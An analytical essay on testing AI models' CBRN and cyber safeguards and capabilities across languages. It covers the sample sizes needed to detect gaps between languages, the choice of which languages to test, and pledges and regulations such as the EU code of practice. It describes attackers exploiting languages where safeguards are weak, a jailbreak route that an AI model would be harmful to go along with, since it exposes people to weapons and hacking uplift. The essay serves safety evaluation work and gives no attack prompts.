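The Forum recommends protected test sets and regular replacement of questions. The institutes put the datasets for the ten-language exercise in a public repository, where anyone can reuse them and any future model may train on them. Testers would have to keep CBRN and cyber questions private. They could check for leaks by adding new, unpublished questions of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the old questions than on the new ones has probably trained on the old ones.

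### How many items are enough?

Suppose a model scores 50% in English and testers want to detect a difference of five percentage points in another language. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If the items in the two languages are unrelated, this formula gives the number per language:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the score (0.5) and d is the difference (0.05). The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 1,570 items per language. The next table uses the same formula to show the smallest difference that test sets of various sizes could reliably detect at a score of about 50%.

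| Items per language | A test set of this size | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cybench | 31 points |
| 156 | Agent tasks in the third joint exercise | 16 points |
| 315 | MultiJail | 11 points |
| 1,000 | CBRNE prompts in one AILuminate set | 6 points |
| 1,570 | | 5 points |
| 4,157 | WMDP | 3 points |

A 40-item test would miss a drop in a model's score from 50% in English to 30% in Korean about half the time. The institutes recognised this problem in the third exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* notes that a 2% difference between two languages amounts to only about three tasks, and gives more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

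Safeguard tests often involve much lower rates. Testers need about 2,300 prompts per language to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers in English from a 2% rate in Thai. Ruling out a high failure rate takes far fewer. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 varied prompts, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%.

#### Using the same items in both languages

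Testers need fewer questions if they translate each one and test the model on both versions. Some questions are harder than others in any language, so if the English and Korean sets contain different questions, one set may be harder by chance. Using the same questions in both removes this source of error, as long as the translations are good.

Only the items with different results in the two languages then tell testers anything about the gap. Suppose a model gets different results on 15% of 460 questions, or 69 of them. If it solves 46 of these only in English and 23 only in Korean, the gap is five points. The required number of items depends on how often the results differ:

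| Share of items with different results | Items needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 15% | about 460 |
| 30% | about 930 |
| 50% | about 1,560 |

In the last row, the results in one language don't predict the results in the other, so using the same items saves almost nothing. Testers won't know the share in advance, so they should run a small pilot first. Native-authored items have no English counterpart, so this method can't be applied to them, which is another reason to keep them in a separate set.

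#### Why repeated attempts help less

Running a small test many times doesn't make up for having few tasks. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks make 400 attempts per language, but a model that can't solve a task will usually fail it all ten times.

This formula shows how many independent items the attempts are worth:

effective items = items × attempts / (1 + (attempts − 1) × ρ)

The number ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences in puzzle difficulty; the rest is luck. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles give about as much information as single attempts at 73 independent puzzles. Even unlimited attempts would give only as much as 80 puzzles. Making ten attempts at each puzzle instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 31 points to about 23, while using 400 different puzzles would lower it to 10.

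Repeated attempts are more useful when testers run the same puzzles in both languages. This removes much of the variation caused by some puzzles being harder than others, so more of what remains is luck, which averages out over repeated attempts. Repeats also show how consistent a model is, which matters if an attacker can keep asking. But they can't show whether the gap between languages would be the same on other puzzles.

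#### Comparing many languages

Testing more languages produces more false alarms. If a tester compares 20 languages with English and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be about 64% if the comparisons were independent. The actual chance is somewhat lower because every comparison uses the same English results. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 20, which nearly doubles the number of items needed. A less demanding solution is to use the first round to find languages that may differ from English, then test those again with new items.

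### Which languages to test

No developer can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the Forum proposes sorting them into three tiers. It doesn't name any languages or say how many belong in each tier.

| Tier | Languages | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A set of high-priority languages | Full capability |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

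"Full capability" presumably means the full range of capability tests, although the Forum doesn't define it. To choose the languages for the top tier, developers would consider how many people speak a language, whether dangerous groups use it, and how much material is available. They would also aim for a variety of language families and scripts. More generally, the Forum wants coverage to reflect threat activity in a region and how likely attackers are to exploit weak safeguards. It suggests a wider selection of languages for jailbreak tests than for capability tests, since an attacker can use a language that few customers use.

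Some of these criteria conflict. Choosing languages by number of speakers and amount of material favours Spanish, while choosing them by weak safeguards favours languages such as Hausa or Lao. The tiers partly resolve this by giving different languages different kinds of tests.

The list for the top tier also leaves out whether a language has its own technical literature, which matters a great deal for capability. By that criterion, Chinese and Russian would be strong candidates for the full tests.

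Even a short list of languages can require a lot of testing, because people speak dialects, mix languages and differ in fluency. The Forum suggests testing combinations of language, cultural context and either fluency or expertise. Ten languages, each tested in three cultural contexts with a fluent and a less fluent user, make 60 combinations. Testers would have to sample from these instead of running a full test on each.

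### Breadth or depth

A developer that can afford 4,600 carefully checked translations could translate 460 questions into each of ten languages and detect gaps of about five points between English and each language. If it instead translated 100 questions into each of 46 languages, the smallest gap it could detect would be about ten points. Both estimates assume that 15% of questions have different results in English and in translation.

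The case for testing a few languages fully is that only a full set of tests can show whether a model is dangerous. Refusal rates alone can't show this. Measuring uplift takes human participants, local experts and a baseline in the same language, and few languages have enough specialists for this. A weak test in 46 languages could also create false confidence, because a developer might advertise the number of languages without mentioning how little it tested in each.

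Testing many languages makes more sense for safeguards. An attacker needs only one language in which the safeguards fail, so testing ten languages well offers little protection if the model complies in an eleventh. A safeguard test also needs relatively few prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in some language, 100 prompts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one. Recognising that answer as harmful still requires a validated judge or a native speaker.

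Others could argue for improving the English tests first. None of the main public benchmarks covers radiological or nuclear weapons even in English, and the best models score near the maximum on Cybench. Translating a test that is too easy or doesn't measure real danger repeats those faults in more languages. Since models usually perform best in English, a better English test is also likely to reveal more of what they can do than another translation of an old one. The institutes followed this reasoning in the cyber strand of their third exercise, when they studied temperature and token limits instead of adding languages.

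This last argument is strong for autonomous cyber agents, where language probably matters least. As a general policy, though, testing in English first could easily mean testing only in English, because developers have to replace the English tests every year or two as models improve and will never finish them.

I think developers should first test safeguards broadly, then test capabilities in selected languages. These should include languages where the safeguards failed and a few with a large technical literature of their own. Where a model's safeguards fail but it can't write a competent answer, the developer can wait, but should repeat the test with every major new model. People who write new English tests can also make them easier to translate later, with very little extra work, by avoiding idioms and choosing answers that a program can check.

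The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the EU to limit multilingual tests to the languages a provider claims to support. It argues that developers lack good tools for measuring these risks outside English and should concentrate on the languages they serve. That limit is reasonable for testing ordinary product quality, but for misuse, the relevant languages are all those a model can understand, including those its documentation doesn't list. One of the two models in the ten-language exercise officially supported only English but could respond in other languages. The proposed rule would not have required its developer to test it in any of them.

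### What has been promised

#### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary pledge (Fortune, 2026), at a summit in India. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the pledge the first of its kind and attribute its multilingual part to years of research and advocacy.

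The pledge leaves companies a lot of freedom. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, signatories will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and may choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. The stated aim is better performance for users around the world. A company could therefore keep its pledge by checking how well a chatbot answers farmers' questions in Hindi, without testing anything related to weapons or hacking.

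Signatories to the pledge promised to publish statistics on how people use AI by the next summit, in Switzerland, according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, but that deadline does not cover the multilingual part of the pledge. By late 2026, no signatory seems to have published a report on how it has carried out that part, though such a report would be easy to miss.

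#### Research priorities

Two international documents also support work on the problem. The Forum writes that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, describes multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on priorities for AI safety research, lists multilingual safety as a shared international priority. These statements can help researchers get funding, but they don't require developers to run tests.

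#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice could have more effect, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CBRN and cyber offence are two of the four risks that these companies must always consider.

The third draft contained a measure on multilingual evaluation. The industry paper objected that developers should not have to cover all major European languages. The final version's appendix on model evaluations doesn't mention test languages, but it requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to match the model's expected use. If a developer's own risk scenario involves an attacker who writes in Russian, regulators have a good argument under these rules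 for asking about tests in Russian.

The code also sets standards that would improve any multilingual test. The glossary of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists large enough samples, statistical power, repeated runs and reported agreement between graders as ways to show that results are sound. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. Twenty days may be enough to run an existing translated test, but is hardly enough to recruit specialists and write a new one.

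#### The institutes and their network

Besides signing statements, the government institutes have run two joint exercises in several languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim of the first as a shared and better way to test models across many languages. The changes between the exercises show that the institutes are improving their methods. But they have not published a multilingual CBRN test, and there is no public sign of another joint exercise since July 2025.

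The institutes are well placed to run one because they can find native-speaking specialists in their own countries and handle sensitive material securely. The Forum suggests that testers document each evaluation's threat model, baseline, cultural assumptions and handling rules in a standard datasheet. Institutes could use these datasheets to compare methods without exchanging any test questions.

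#### A push for more languages

In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, adopted a five-year goal of making AI usable for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current models serve poorly. They plan to build open language data, benchmarks and working tools. The Gates Foundation's announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), mentions safety mainly in connection with privacy, consent and control over data, and doesn't mention CBRN or cyber risks.

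If the project succeeds, models will answer more competently in languages where they now often produce nonsense. Most of this will benefit speakers of those languages, but competent harmful answers will also become more likely unless safeguards improve too. The signatories plan to work out the project's structure over the coming year, so they could still add safeguard tests to its benchmarks.
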